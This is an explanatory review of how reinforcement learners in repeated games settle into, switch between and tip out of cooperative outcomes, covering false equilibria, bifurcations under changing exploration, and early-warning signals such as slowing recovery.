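Rare updates can also sustain cooperation indefinitely. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng et al.) studies ordinary Q-learners that explore with probability ε, instead of using softmax, in the one-shot donation game with cost c and benefit b. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which each agent takes its better action. But the learners can get stuck at a false equilibrium, where their estimated values of cooperating and defecting are equal and they cooperate most of the time.

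With b = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and two agents that ignore the future, the values of cooperating and defecting are both about 2.8 at the false equilibrium. While both agents prefer to cooperate, cooperating earns 2.8 on average and defecting earns 3.8. The agents try defecting only 5% of the time, so its value rises slowly. Once it overtakes the value of cooperating, both agents switch to defecting, which now earns only 0.2 because the partner has switched too. They now update the value of defecting 95% of the time, so it falls quickly and they return to cooperating. This value falls about 50 times as fast as it rises, so the agents prefer cooperation about 98% of the time.

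The false equilibrium exists only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

When b = 4c, the limit is 0.5. The table gives the cooperation rates calculated from the formulas with b = 4 and c = 1.

| Exploration rate ε | Cooperation at the false equilibrium | Cooperation when both agents prefer to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 15% |
| 0.5 | Does not exist | 25% |

Agents whose values start high enough end up at the false equilibrium, while those with low starting values can end up defecting.

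This calculation assumes that both agents have the same values and so switch together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) had already found the same kind of resting point and a critical exploration rate. They also found that learning can be chaotic when the agents' four values are free to differ. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to agents that explore at different rates.

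Timing matters because an agent that returns to cooperation alone gets exploited. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tests the effect of timing with Q-learners that set prices for two competing sellers, where a high price corresponds to cooperation. The learners hardly colluded once their price updates were far enough out of step.

### How chance moves learners between stable outcomes

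Learners never leave a stable outcome under deterministic equations, but real learners can, because each batch of experience contains random errors. Geng and colleagues calculated how often this happens in the Stag Hunt when a learner plays against a copy of itself. The learner keeps hunting stag as long as it values stag above hare, so it switches only when errors reverse that order.

Let G be the average payoff advantage of the learner's usual action, B the batch size, and σ² a measure of how much the sampled payoffs vary. If batches are large enough to contain both actions, the rate of switching is roughly proportional to

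exp[−B G² / (α σ²)]

Doubling the batch size squares this factor, so a factor of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. Halving the learning rate has the same effect.

Geng and colleagues simulated a version in which two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. A lone stag hunter gets nothing, and its partner gets 2. Agents that started by hunting hare moved to stag quickly when the batches were small, but stayed with hare when the batches were large. The formula also explains why agents that moved to stag rarely went back to hare. With very little exploration, G²/σ² is 4 for agents that hunt stag and only 1/16 for agents that hunt hare. A hare hunter rarely tries stag, so it estimates stag's value from a few samples. If its partner happens to try stag in some of the same rounds, stag looks much better than it is.

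The same effect may help agents on networks. In Geng and colleagues' public goods game on networks, agents with fewer connections reached cooperation sooner. These agents had fewer interactions between updates, so their batches were smaller.

### Which outcome holds learners longer?

When exploration is rare, stag holds learners longer whenever it is the better choice against a partner that is equally likely to hunt either animal. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, where hare always pays 3, a hunter facing such a partner should choose hare, and all-hare has the larger basin of attraction under the replicator dynamics. But the formula shows that all-stag can still last longer:

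| Exploration rate ε | G²/σ² for all-stag | G²/σ² for all-hare | Outcome that lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | All-stag |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | All-hare |

At ε = 0.1, all-hare has a much larger payoff advantage (2.8, compared with 0.8), but its random error is also much larger. At ε = 0.2, partners try hare more often, which makes stag less profitable and its payoffs less predictable. Basin size therefore helps predict where learners go first, but not where they spend most of their time. The formula's main weakness is that a copy always switches at the same moment as the learner. Two separate learners would have to leave all-hare one at a time, which should be harder.

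*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies separate learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who remember the last round and use a version of SARSA that averages over their possible next actions. Without random errors, at most 40–50% of random starting values led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which restores cooperation after a mistake. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 interactions, more than 80% of 1,000 runs reached this strategy. The shares of Always Defect and Grim Trigger first rose and then fell, which suggests that learners left these strategies more easily.

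The effect held for many other settings, though learners cooperated little at ε = 0.3 and learned slowly when exploration was very rare. Changing the batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 had no consistent effect. This doesn't contradict the exponential formula, because larger batches reduce random errors but also leave time for fewer updates.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, analysed ordinary Q-learners that have the same one-round memory and never stop exploring. They proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, these learners keep returning to a certain set of strategy pairs wherever they start. No single strategy is permanent, so Meylahn and Schäfer asked what share of the time learners spend in each one.

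They assume that learners stay longest with the strategy that is most costly to abandon. For each strategy, they find the situation where the values of the two actions are closest, since that is where random errors can most easily reverse the order. In the donation game with almost no exploration, a single departure from Always Defect costs c. A single departure from Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has a net cost of γ(b − c) − c. This is the larger cost if

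γ > 2c/(b − c)

which is twice the discount factor that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs to be stable. With b = 4 and c = 1, the strategy is stable above 0.33 but holds learners longer than defection only above 0.67. At ε = 0.1, these thresholds rise to 0.43 and 0.85. Between them, agents can learn to cooperate but should spend more of their time defecting.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the general rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. It predicted whether cooperative strategies would dominate with a score of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored 0.95 at predicting whether the agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection, and 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, one agent often cooperated while the other defected. The rule doesn't account for differences in the size of the random errors,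 which matter in the Stag Hunt formula.

### How to tell lasting cooperation from temporary cooperation

A flat cooperation rate is weak evidence that learning has finished. Goll and colleagues advise researchers to watch all the action values, because a rarely updated value may still be drifting while the policy looks constant.

A quicker test is to hold the partner's policy fixed and make an agent try the action it has been neglecting. In the two-million-step example, about 200 forced defections would raise the value for defecting from 2.5 to 15, equal to the value for cooperating. The same test exposes the false equilibrium, where defecting against a partner that mostly cooperates earns 1 more per round. In games with memory or a changing environment, the agent should return to its usual policy after each forced action, so that the action's value includes any later punishment or damage.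 If cooperation is stable, defecting will still have the lower value after many trials.

Changing the learning settings can also help. The false equilibrium disappears when agents explore enough, and cooperation that depends on simultaneous updates should break down when agents update at different times. But more exploration can also destabilise cooperation that agents have good reason to maintain, so a collapse is less informative than survival. Large batches, if used from the start, keep one value from falling far behind the other, but they also make it harder for learners to escape a stable but bad outcome.

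When learners can jump between outcomes, a single run may give a poor estimate of the long-run average. Meylahn and Schäfer compared ten runs for each setting. One started with all values at the maximum, one with all at the minimum, three at the values of the three equilibria and five at random. They treated the result as settled only if the share of time spent in each main strategy differed by less than five percentage points between runs. With low learning and exploration rates, the runs often failed this test even after 200 million steps.

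## How can a small change in exploration tip learners into another outcome?

Random errors can carry learners out of a stable outcome, but a slight rise in exploration can make the outcome itself disappear.

### The fold in the Stag Hunt

Suppose two softmax learners in the Stag Hunt act alike, each hunting stag with probability x. Stag pays 4x on average and hare pays 3, so x is a fixed point if

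x = 1 / (1 + exp[−(4x − 3)/T])

The table gives the solutions at several temperatures.

| Temperature T | Stable, mostly stag | Saddle | Stable, mostly hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% | 83% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 87% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.27 | 95% | 89% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.28 | None | None | Below 0.01% |
| 1.00 | None | None | 6% |

As T rises from 0.20 to 0.27, agents that hunt stag hardly change their behaviour. At T ≈ 0.279, where their fixed point meets the saddle and vanishes, they still hunt stag 92% of the time. Just above that temperature, the probability that they hunt stag falls to about 0.002%. Mathematicians call this kind of tipping point a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation.

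The fold occurs because each agent reacts to the other's exploration. If both agents become slightly less likely to hunt stag, the expected payoff from stag falls, and softmax then changes x further. This further change is 4x(1 − x)/T times the original one. The disturbance dies away if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The factor is exactly 1 at the fold. At T = 0.2, it is about 0.16 at the stable fixed point and 2.8 at the saddle.

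Lowering T again doesn't bring cooperation back. At T = 0.2 the stag outcome exists once more, but the agents are now deep in the basin of all-hare and stay there. This dependence on past settings is called hysteresis.

Raising T further doesn't help either. The remaining fixed point moves towards 50% stag but never reaches it. There can't be a fixed point between 50% and 75%, because hare has the higher payoff in that range and softmax would make the agents hunt stag less than half the time. Lowering T slowly therefore leads to all-hare, however high it has been.

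A short rise in exploration can be harmless, because the agents need time to revise their values. With a learning rate of 0.01, the batch equations predict that agents hunting stag at T = 0.2 recover from 200 updates at T = 0.35, but not from 400. At T = 1, about 65 updates are enough to tip them.

### The pitchfork in a matching game

A different bifurcation occurs if two agents each get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. If both choose the first action with probability x, its payoff advantage is 2x − 1. This is zero at x = 1/2, so choosing at random is a fixed point at every temperature, but it is stable only above T = 0.5.

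Below T = 0.5, two stable fixed points move away from the centre, one towards each action. At T = 0.49 the agents choose their favoured action 62% of the time, and at T = 0.4 about 86%. On a graph of x against T, the single line splits into three, so this is called a pitchfork bifurcation. The change is gradual, and which action the agents settle on depends on chance. If T rises above 0.5 again, they return to random choice, and their earlier agreement has no lasting effect.

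The pitchfork depends on the two actions being exactly equal. If matching on the first action gives a payoff of 1.1 instead of 1, the agents always move towards that action as T falls slowly from a high value. Agreement on the second action is also stable at low temperatures, but it vanishes in a fold when T rises to about 0.44.

Kianercy and Galstyan put both bifurcations in one picture. For agents that act alike, they write the fixed-point condition as

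ax + b = ln[x/(1 − x)]

The matching game has a = 2/T and b = −1/T, while the Stag Hunt has a = 4/T and b = −3/T. On a map of a and b, two curves of folds enclose the region with three fixed points and meet at a cusp at a = 4, b = −2. The matching game passes through the cusp at T = 0.5, but most games cross one of the fold curves instead.

### What temporary exploration selects

Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of sudden jumps caused by gradual changes. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) applied it to softmax learners whose exploration rises and later falls to zero.

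In a symmetric game with two actions, they found that enough exploration leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, where everyone chooses the action that has the higher expected payoff against a partner equally likely to choose either. In the Stag Hunt, this means everyone hunts hare.

In the Stag Hunt, one agent can move both agents from hunting stag to hunting hare by temporarily exploring more. While it chooses almost at random, its partner does better by hunting hare. Once the partner has switched, the first agent also does better by hunting hare when it stops exploring. If the partner hardly explores, the first agent has to raise its temperature, which sets how randomly it chooses, to about 0.91 to cause the switch.

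Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that exploration can multiply or divide the agents' final payoffs by any number M, however large. Their proof uses two games:

| Agent's payoff | Both choose A | Agent chooses A, partner B | Agent chooses B, partner A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration harmful | 2M | 0 | 2M − 1 | 2 |
| Exploration helpful | 2M | 1.5 | 2M − 1 | 2 |

When M = 100, B yields 100.5 against a random partner in the harmful game and A yields 100. Agents that start near A and explore little end up earning 200 each, but after enough exploration they end up earning 2. In the helpful game, A yields 100.75 against a random partner and B yields 100.5. Agents that start near B would stay there and earn 2 each without exploration, but exploration moves them to A, where they earn 200. Raising A's payoff against B from 0 to 1.5 is enough to reverse the effect of exploration.

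The gains and losses have no limit because learners respond only to the difference in payoff between their own actions. In the harmful game, A's advantage is 3x − 2 for every M, where x is the probability that the partner chooses A. Two agents that act alike therefore tip at T ≈ 0.32, however much they stand to lose.

The theorem uses specially chosen games, so it doesn't establish how often exploration causes large gains or losses. But the comparison against a random partner shows which effect to expect in a given symmetric game.

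### When the agents want different outcomes

The prediction is less clear in the Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to match but prefer different actions. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, the first agent gets 1.5 and the second gets 1 if both choose A. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. They get nothing if they don't match.

In their simulations, changing only the second agent's exploration schedule could change the final outcome. Two extreme cases help explain why. Suppose both agents start by choosing A:

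- If only the first agent explores and becomes almost random, the second expects 0.5 from A and 1 from B. It switches to B, and the first agent follows when it stops exploring.
- If only the second agent explores, the first expects 0.75 from A and 0.5 from B. It stays with A, and the second agent eventually returns.

If both learners explore heavily, the one that stops exploring first can settle on its preferred action and lead the other to choose it. Risk dominance favours B in this game, but it doesn't depend on when each learner stops exploring.

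*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives an example in which a temporary rise in exploration helps one agent and hurts the other. Matching on A gives the agents payoffs of 10 and 2, and matching on B gives them 5 and 4. They start close to both choosing B, with the first agent's exploration temperature at 1 and the second's fixed at 2. This starting outcome disappears when the first agent's temperature exceeds about 1.5. After the temperature returns to 1, the first agent chooses A more than 99% of the time and the second about 73%. The total payoff rises from about 7.5 to 8.7, but the second agent's payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

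### When exploration rescues cooperation

In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration can remove the defecting outcome instead. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* reports that moderate entropy regularisation can lead patient actor-critic learners to cooperation from any starting policy. They cooperate slightly less than they would without regularisation, and too much of it makes their choices random.

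We can see how this works in the version of the game where any defection leads to the degraded state. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p in both states. The long-run advantage of cooperating is then

γ(b₁ − b₂)p² − c

where c is the cost of cooperating, and b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the prosperous and degraded states. At a fixed point, the log-odds of cooperating equal this advantage divided by η, the weight on the entropy reward. The table uses γ = 0.9, b₁ = 7, b₂ = 2 and c = 1.

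| Entropy weight η | Cooperation at the defecting outcome | Cooperation at the cooperative outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 | None | 98.5% |
| 1.0 | None | 96% |
| 1.5 | None | 61% |
| 3.0 | None | 52% |

The defecting outcome disappears in a fold at η ≈ 0.73. Agents that have been defecting then learn to cooperate, and they keep cooperating even if η later falls, so hysteresis now favours cooperation.

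Exploration has opposite effects in these two games because it changes the value of cooperating in opposite directions. Stag hunters already rely on each other, and exploration makes each of them less reliable. Defectors in the two-state game gain nothing by cooperating alone, but when both explore, they sometimes cooperate together and restore the prosperous state. Restoring it is also worth more if they are likely to cooperate afterwards.

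Strong exploration brings both agents close to p = 0.5, so the rescue works only if the payoffs and the agents' patience let cooperation grow from there. The earlier calculation for that starting policy showed that cooperation can grow if b₁ = 7 and γ is above 0.8, but not if b₁ = 4. With b₁ = 4, raising exploration sharply and then slowly lowering it would lead to defection, as it leads to hare in the Stag Hunt.

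### Lowering exploration on a schedule

Designers often start training with a lot of exploration and reduce it over time. If they reduce it slowly enough, the agents follow the fixed point that begins at random choice. Two stag hunters that start at x = 0.95 will keep hunting stag if T is 0.2 throughout, but not if T starts at 1 and slowly falls to 0.2. Both runs end at the same T, so a designer who records only the final value can't explain the difference.

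Starting with high exploration makes the result depend less on the agents' initial policies, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a game in which two agents had ten actions each and always received the same payoff. They ran it from 100 starting points, each near a different pair of actions. After one cycle of rising and falling exploration, all 100 runs ended at the best outcome, worth 10. When one agent explored less, all 100 ended at an outcome worth about 9.6, including those that had started near the best one.

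The same procedure can also be used to choose among equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) follows quantal response equilibria to select one equilibrium of a game used for evaluating language models. The selected equilibrium was the least risky of 128, measured by the players' expected payoffs when they are unsure which equilibrium the others will play. A low-risk equilibrium is useful when players can't coordinate, but it can give them lower payoffs than another equilibrium would, as hunting hare does in the Stag Hunt.

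*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) proposes deliberately using bifurcations to move a population away from a wasteful technology it is locked into. To do this safely, a designer has to know which outcome will replace the old one. If the goal is all-stag, the designer should keep exploration below the fold, start the agents in the all-stag basin, or change the payoffs so that stag is the better choice against a partner who chooses at random.

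Another option is to guide the agents into the right basin by other means and then remove the guidance. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) adds a correction to each agent's updates to account for the other agent's learning. In 80 runs of a Stag Hunt, 31% of ordinary learners reached cooperation, compared with 41% of those that used the correction throughout and 43% when it faded out after the agents had entered the cooperative basin. The gain therefore survived the correction's removal, but 80 runs are too few to show that fading it out is better than keeping it.

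Cooperation can collapse after heavy exploration for reasons other than a fold. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents, all sharing one neural network, to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. They lowered the temperature on a fixed schedule and measured cooperation after training ended. Agents that had explored more early in training cooperated less afterwards. Weng and Lee attribute this mainly to the shared network, which became worse at telling situations that called for cooperation from those that called for defection. Cooperation held up better when they divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network.

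## Why does learning slow down near a tipping point, and can that give warning?

As exploration rises towards the fold in the Stag Hunt, the agents' average behaviour changes little. At T = 0.27 they still hunt stag 95% of the time. But near the fold they take far longer to recover from a disturbance, such as a run of bad luck that makes them hunt stag less often. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and have tried to use it to warn of sudden changes in ecosystems and the climate.

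Some authors also use "critical slowing down" for the slow progress of learners that start near the boundary between two basins of attraction. That delay involves a tipping point in the starting policy and occurs even if every parameter stays fixed. Slow recovery, by contrast, is a sign that a parameter such as the temperature is close to its tipping point.

### Waiting at a saddle

Learners that start very close to a separatrix move along it towards the saddle. All rates of change are zero at the saddle and small nearby, so the learners linger there. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, derive how long this takes. Let δ be the learners' distance from the separatrix when they arrive, and λ the positive eigenvalue at the saddle. The distance grows as δe^(λt), so the time until it reaches some larger value κ is

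t = (1/λ) ln(κ/δ)

Starting ten times closer to the boundary always adds the same delay, ln(10)/λ.

For two stag hunters that act alike, λ follows from the learning equation for the log-odds L of hunting stag:

dL/dt = (α/T)(4x − 3) − αL

For each unit of a small deviation in L, the first term changes by α times 4x(1 − x)/T, the factor that equals 1 at the fold, and the forgetting term changes by −α. A small deviation from any fixed point therefore grows at the rate

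α [4x(1 − x)/T − 1]

At T = 0.2 the saddle is at x = 0.83, where this rate is about 1.84α. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, starting ten times closer to the saddle adds about 125 updates, and starting a million times closer adds only about 750.

The tutorial *Multi-stability* measures the slowdown in the Ecological Public Good. The boundary lies where the second agent starts with a cooperation probability of about 0.164758. Runs that started right beside this boundary took about ten times as long to converge as those near full cooperation, and about four times as long as those near full defection.

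The delay isn't even longer because it grows only logarithmically as the starting point nears the boundary. A run that started at 0.2 took 253 steps, and one that started closer to the boundary, at 0.175, took 298. Putting these two runs into the formula gives a λ of roughly 0.028 per step, so a start within 0.00000015 of the boundary should take about 700 steps.

These learners approach the saddle quickly, stay near it for much of the run and then leave quickly for either cooperation or defection. An experimenter who stops the run too early could mistake this plateau for a third outcome. Learners that reach cooperation late end up at the same fixed point as those that reach it early, and they recover from disturbances there just as fast.

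### Slower recovery near a fold

At a stable fixed point, 4x(1 − x)/T is below 1, so deviations shrink. The recovery rate is

α [1 − 4x(1 − x)/T]

Forgetting pulls the agents back at rate α, and their influence on each other offsets part of this pull. The table shows how the balance changes as exploration rises. The last column assumes a learning rate of 0.01.

| Temperature T | Probability of stag | Recovery rate | Updates needed to halve a disturbance |
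|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.2% | 0.85α | 80 |
| 0.25 | 97.2% | 0.57α | 120 |
| 0.27 | 95.3% | 0.33α | 210 |
| 0.278 | 93.3% | 0.10α | 730 |

The recovery rate reaches zero at the fold, near temperature T = 0.2786. Most of the drop happens close to the fold. When T has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, almost two thirds of the way to the fold, the recovery rate has fallen by only a third.

This pattern is typical of folds. Near a fold, the gap between the stable fixed point and the saddle is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance in T, and the recovery rate is proportional to the gap. For the stag hunters, the rate close to the fold is about 3.9α√(0.2786 − T), so it halves when the remaining distance falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

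Learning is also slow just beyond the fold, because the rates of change are still close to zero where the fixed point used to be. Suppose the stag hunters have settled at T = 0.20 and a designer raises T to 0.28. With a learning rate of 0.01, their probability of hunting stag takes about 4,200 updates to fall to 50%, and it stays above 90% for about 3,700 of these.

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) calls such a region the ghost of the vanished state, and notes that quick action can still rescue an ecosystem that has already passed its tipping point. The stag hunters will likewise recover if the designer returns T to 0.20 while they still hunt stag more than 83% of the time.

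### A slow region in a navigation task

Barfuss and Mann found a slowdown that could have either cause. A single agent had to navigate a grid of 11 patches but could sense only whether there was a wall immediately to its east or west. It got a reward of 1 for reaching one patch and a penalty of 1 for reaching the patch below it. They ran the learning equations for many combinations of discount factor and intensity of choice, each from 15 random starting policies, and counted the updates until the policy changed by less than 0.00001 per update.

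When the agent also remembered its last action or its last observation, learning took clearly longer around the settings that led to high rewards. An agent without memory did not slow down there. Barfuss and Mann interpret the result as critical slowing down before a bifurcation, and suggest that designers could use the slowdown to search for good settings more efficiently.

The result shows that learning can slow down near a change in outcome even without a second learner. But the average time to settle from random starts doesn't distinguish slow recovery from delays at a saddle. To tell them apart, an experimenter could restart the agent close to its final policy and time its return. The return would take longer near a bifurcation, but a saddle elsewhere would not affect it.

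### From slow recovery to warning signs

In a real learner, random errors keep disturbing the policy, so an observer may be able to detect slow recovery without intervening. Suppose each update shrinks a deviation by a fraction r and adds a random error with variance s². In the long run, the variance V of the deviations must satisfy

V = (1 − r)² V + s²

For small r, this gives V ≈ s²/(2r). Halving the speed of recovery doubles the variance, because old errors are still present when new ones arrive. Between T = 0.20 and T = 0.278, the variance of the stag hunters' log-odds rises about ninefold.

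Slow recovery also makes the policy resemble its recent past. The correlation between deviations τ updates apart, called autocorrelation, is about e^(−rτ). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives equivalent formulas for ecosystems.

How visible the warning is depends heavily on the time between measurements. With a learning rate of 0.01, the autocorrelation between measurements 100 updates apart rises from 0.43 at T = 0.20 to 0.91 at T = 0.278. For measurements one update apart, it rises only from 0.992 to 0.999, which would be hard to notice.

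Variance can also rise for reasons other than slow recovery. The ninefold figure assumes that the random errors stay the same size, but a stag hunter's payoff becomes less predictable as its partner explores more. For learners that average their rewards over batches of a fixed size, this makes the variance of the errors about 4.5 times as large. The total rise in variance is then about fortyfold, and much of it isn't caused by slow recovery. Autocorrelation is a better measure of recovery here because it doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

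### Tests in simulated cooperation

*Critical Transitions and Early Warning Signals in Repeated Cooperation Games* (Hofer, Jaeger and Fuellsack, 2018) simulated individual agents in a repeated game and detected early-warning signals of sudden shifts. *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation* (Füllsack, Kapeller and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to try to improve predictions of such shifts in a repeated public goods game.

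A more direct test is to disturb cooperation and time its recovery. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) did this by adding a single cheater to a simulated community whose network of contacts kept changing. As the risk of collapse rose, the community took longer on average to eliminate the cheater. The reliability of this warning depends on how cheaters evolve in the community.

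*Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for five kinds of neural network used to predict which strategy would take over a simulated population. Each population had 100 agents that played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network, and 10% of them started as defectors. At every step, one random agent copied a neighbour's strategy, with a higher chance of copying more successful neighbours. The run ended when all agents used the same strategy. There were 20,000 runs per setting. The predictions were based on the numbers of cooperators, defectors and links between them in the early part of each run.

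When payoffs strongly influenced which neighbour an agent copied, the networks predicted the outcome correctly only about 60% of the time with 30 to 100 steps of data. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because collapse and recovery were about equally common at this setting. Predictions were more accurate with 500 or 1,000 steps, but the warning came later. With one change per step, each agent has already had about ten chances to switch after 1,000 steps.

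Accuracy was high when payoffs had only a weak influence, but nearly all of those populations recovered, so a network could score well by always predicting recovery. Few of the predictions of collapse were correct.

These networks learned to predict which outcome a population would reach from its current state while the parameters stayed fixed. Their success or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether slow recovery can give warning of a fold.

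Kuehn and colleagues developed a warning sign for learners or populations leaving a saddle. Near the saddle, the distance travelled grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. They tried this in a simulated snowdrift game, in which mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff but a player gets more by defecting against a cooperator. The agents could also change partners. Almost all of them cooperated for long periods, interrupted by sudden outbreaks of defection.

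The logarithm changed direction before some of the outbreaks. But Kuehn and colleagues set no threshold for raising an alarm in this game, so there are no error rates for it. They did measure the method's errors on records of measles outbreaks from 60 British cities, where it did better than chance but was far from perfect. The method can't give much warning, because its signal appears only after the departure has begun.

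Slow recovery can also precede cycles. In *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (Grassi, 2026), agents respond to incentives from a shared environment that stores the effects of their past disagreements. If the environment and the agents affect each other too strongly, coordination gives way to oscillation through a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation. Recovery time and variance both rise as the system approaches this threshold.

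Ordinary Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma should show the same warning sign before they start to cycle. In Goll and colleagues' equations, disturbances that push the two agents in opposite directions shrink at a rate of about 0.10α when the discount factor is 0.5. The rate falls to 0.02α at a discount factor of 0.7 and reaches zero near 0.75, where the cycling begins.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) measured autocorrelation in simulated communities of language-model agents. In communities without benevolence, the autocorrelation between successive observations of population size reached 0.993, higher than in the baseline communities. This is consistent with slower recovery, but a population that changes gradually will also have high autocorrelation. The comparison doesn't establish that autocorrelation could predict a collapse in a new community.

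Published tests with reinforcement learners that report both missed collapses and false alarms seem to be lacking.

### Sudden changes without slow recovery

Some sudden changes give no such sign because the current state hasn't become less stable. Hastings and colleagues distinguish several causes that can apply to learners:

- **Random errors.** A few unlucky batches can carry learners over a separatrix at any temperature. Stag hunters at T = 0.20 recover quickly from small disturbances up to the moment of the jump.
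- **A single large shock.** A designer may reset one agent, or replace it with a defector, and so move the joint policy directly into another basin.
- **Fast parameter change.** If the payoffs change faster than agents can adjust, their old policy may suddenly lie in a different basin. This can happen even if a slow change between the same two settings would have kept them in a good outcome.
- **The end of a long transient.** In the example of Goll and colleagues, cooperation lasted two million steps and then collapsed without any change in the parameters. The agents had never reached a stable state, so there was no stable state to weaken.

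Even when a parameter changes slowly, the usual warning signs can reverse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, analyse a basin of attraction that becomes narrower and steeper. The steeper sides speed up recovery, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but a jump out of the narrower basin becomes more likely.

Exploration can hide an approaching fold in a similar way. In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, b₁ = 7, b₂ = 2 and c = 1, the defecting outcome disappears when the entropy weight η reaches about 0.73. For agents that cooperate with the same probability p in both states, the recovery rate is

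(α/T) [η − 9p²(1 − p)]

| Entropy weight η | Cooperation at the defecting outcome | Recovery rate, in units of α/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 21% | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.14 |

A larger η pulls the agents back more strongly, and at first this outweighs their growing influence on each other. Recovery is as fast at η = 0.6 as at η = 0.3. An observer who relied on slow recovery as a warning would see nothing unusual until η was most of the way to the fold, although average cooperation would already have risen sixfold.

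### False alarms

Slow recovery doesn't always lead to a sudden change. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases of slowing without a shift and shifts without slowing. At the pitchfork in the matching game, for example, play returns to random choice more slowly as T falls towards 0.5. The recovery rate is α(1 − 0.5/T), which is only about 0.02α at T = 0.51, but the change that follows is gradual and reversible.

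False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose 1% of learning systems collapse, and a method detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 10% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 systems, it will give 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (November 2026) show in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* that a signal can exist and still be of little use. They began with models in which a honey bee colony collapses when the death rate of its foragers passes a threshold, and recovery slows beforehand. But in a simulated year of data, no lasting signal was statistically significant, however often they sampled. In much longer simulations, signals became significant only after about 1,600 days.

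They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes in 2018. Five colonies had severe mite infestations and collapsed, while five treated colonies survived. For each indicator, the table gives the probability that its trend ranks a randomly chosen collapsing colony as more endangered than a randomly chosen survivor, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

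| Indicator | Daily averages | Measurements every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, but they also rose in colonies that survived. A falling mean temperature was a slightly better warning than either. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, so these results don't show that the indicators fail in general.

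Proverbio and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results. Hive temperature is only a rough guide to a colony's strength, and mortality may have changed too quickly for the theory to apply. The random fluctuations in temperature were strongly correlated over time, whereas the standard formulas assume that each disturbance is independent of the last.

The same problems could arise with learning agents. For example, an agent that replays past experience learns from the same events repeatedly, which can make its successive errors similar. This would raise autocorrelation even if recovery were no slower.

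### What would an observer of learning agents need to measure?

The observer first needs to know which quantity recovers slowly. In the Stag Hunt, if both agents hunt stag too rarely, each gives the other a reason to hunt it even less, so shared deviations last longer. If one hunts stag too often and the other too rarely, each pushes the other back, and these opposite deviations shrink at the rate α[1 + 4x(1 − x)/T], which increases as the system approaches the fold.

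The next table compares T = 0.20 with T = 0.278 for two agents whose random errors are independent and equally strong at both temperatures.

| Quantity | Change in its variance |
|---|---|
| Average of the two agents' log-odds | 8.8 times as large |
| One agent's log-odds | 5.4 times as large |
| Difference between the two agents' log-odds | 39% smaller |

An observer who monitored only the difference between the agents would conclude that they were becoming more stable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a system described by a position and a velocity. The position's autocorrelation approaches 1 near the tipping point, but the velocity's doesn't.

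Kuehn and colleagues tracked two quantities in their snowdrift game. The density of links between cooperators and defectors showed a clear rise in variance before oscillations began, but the share of cooperators did not.

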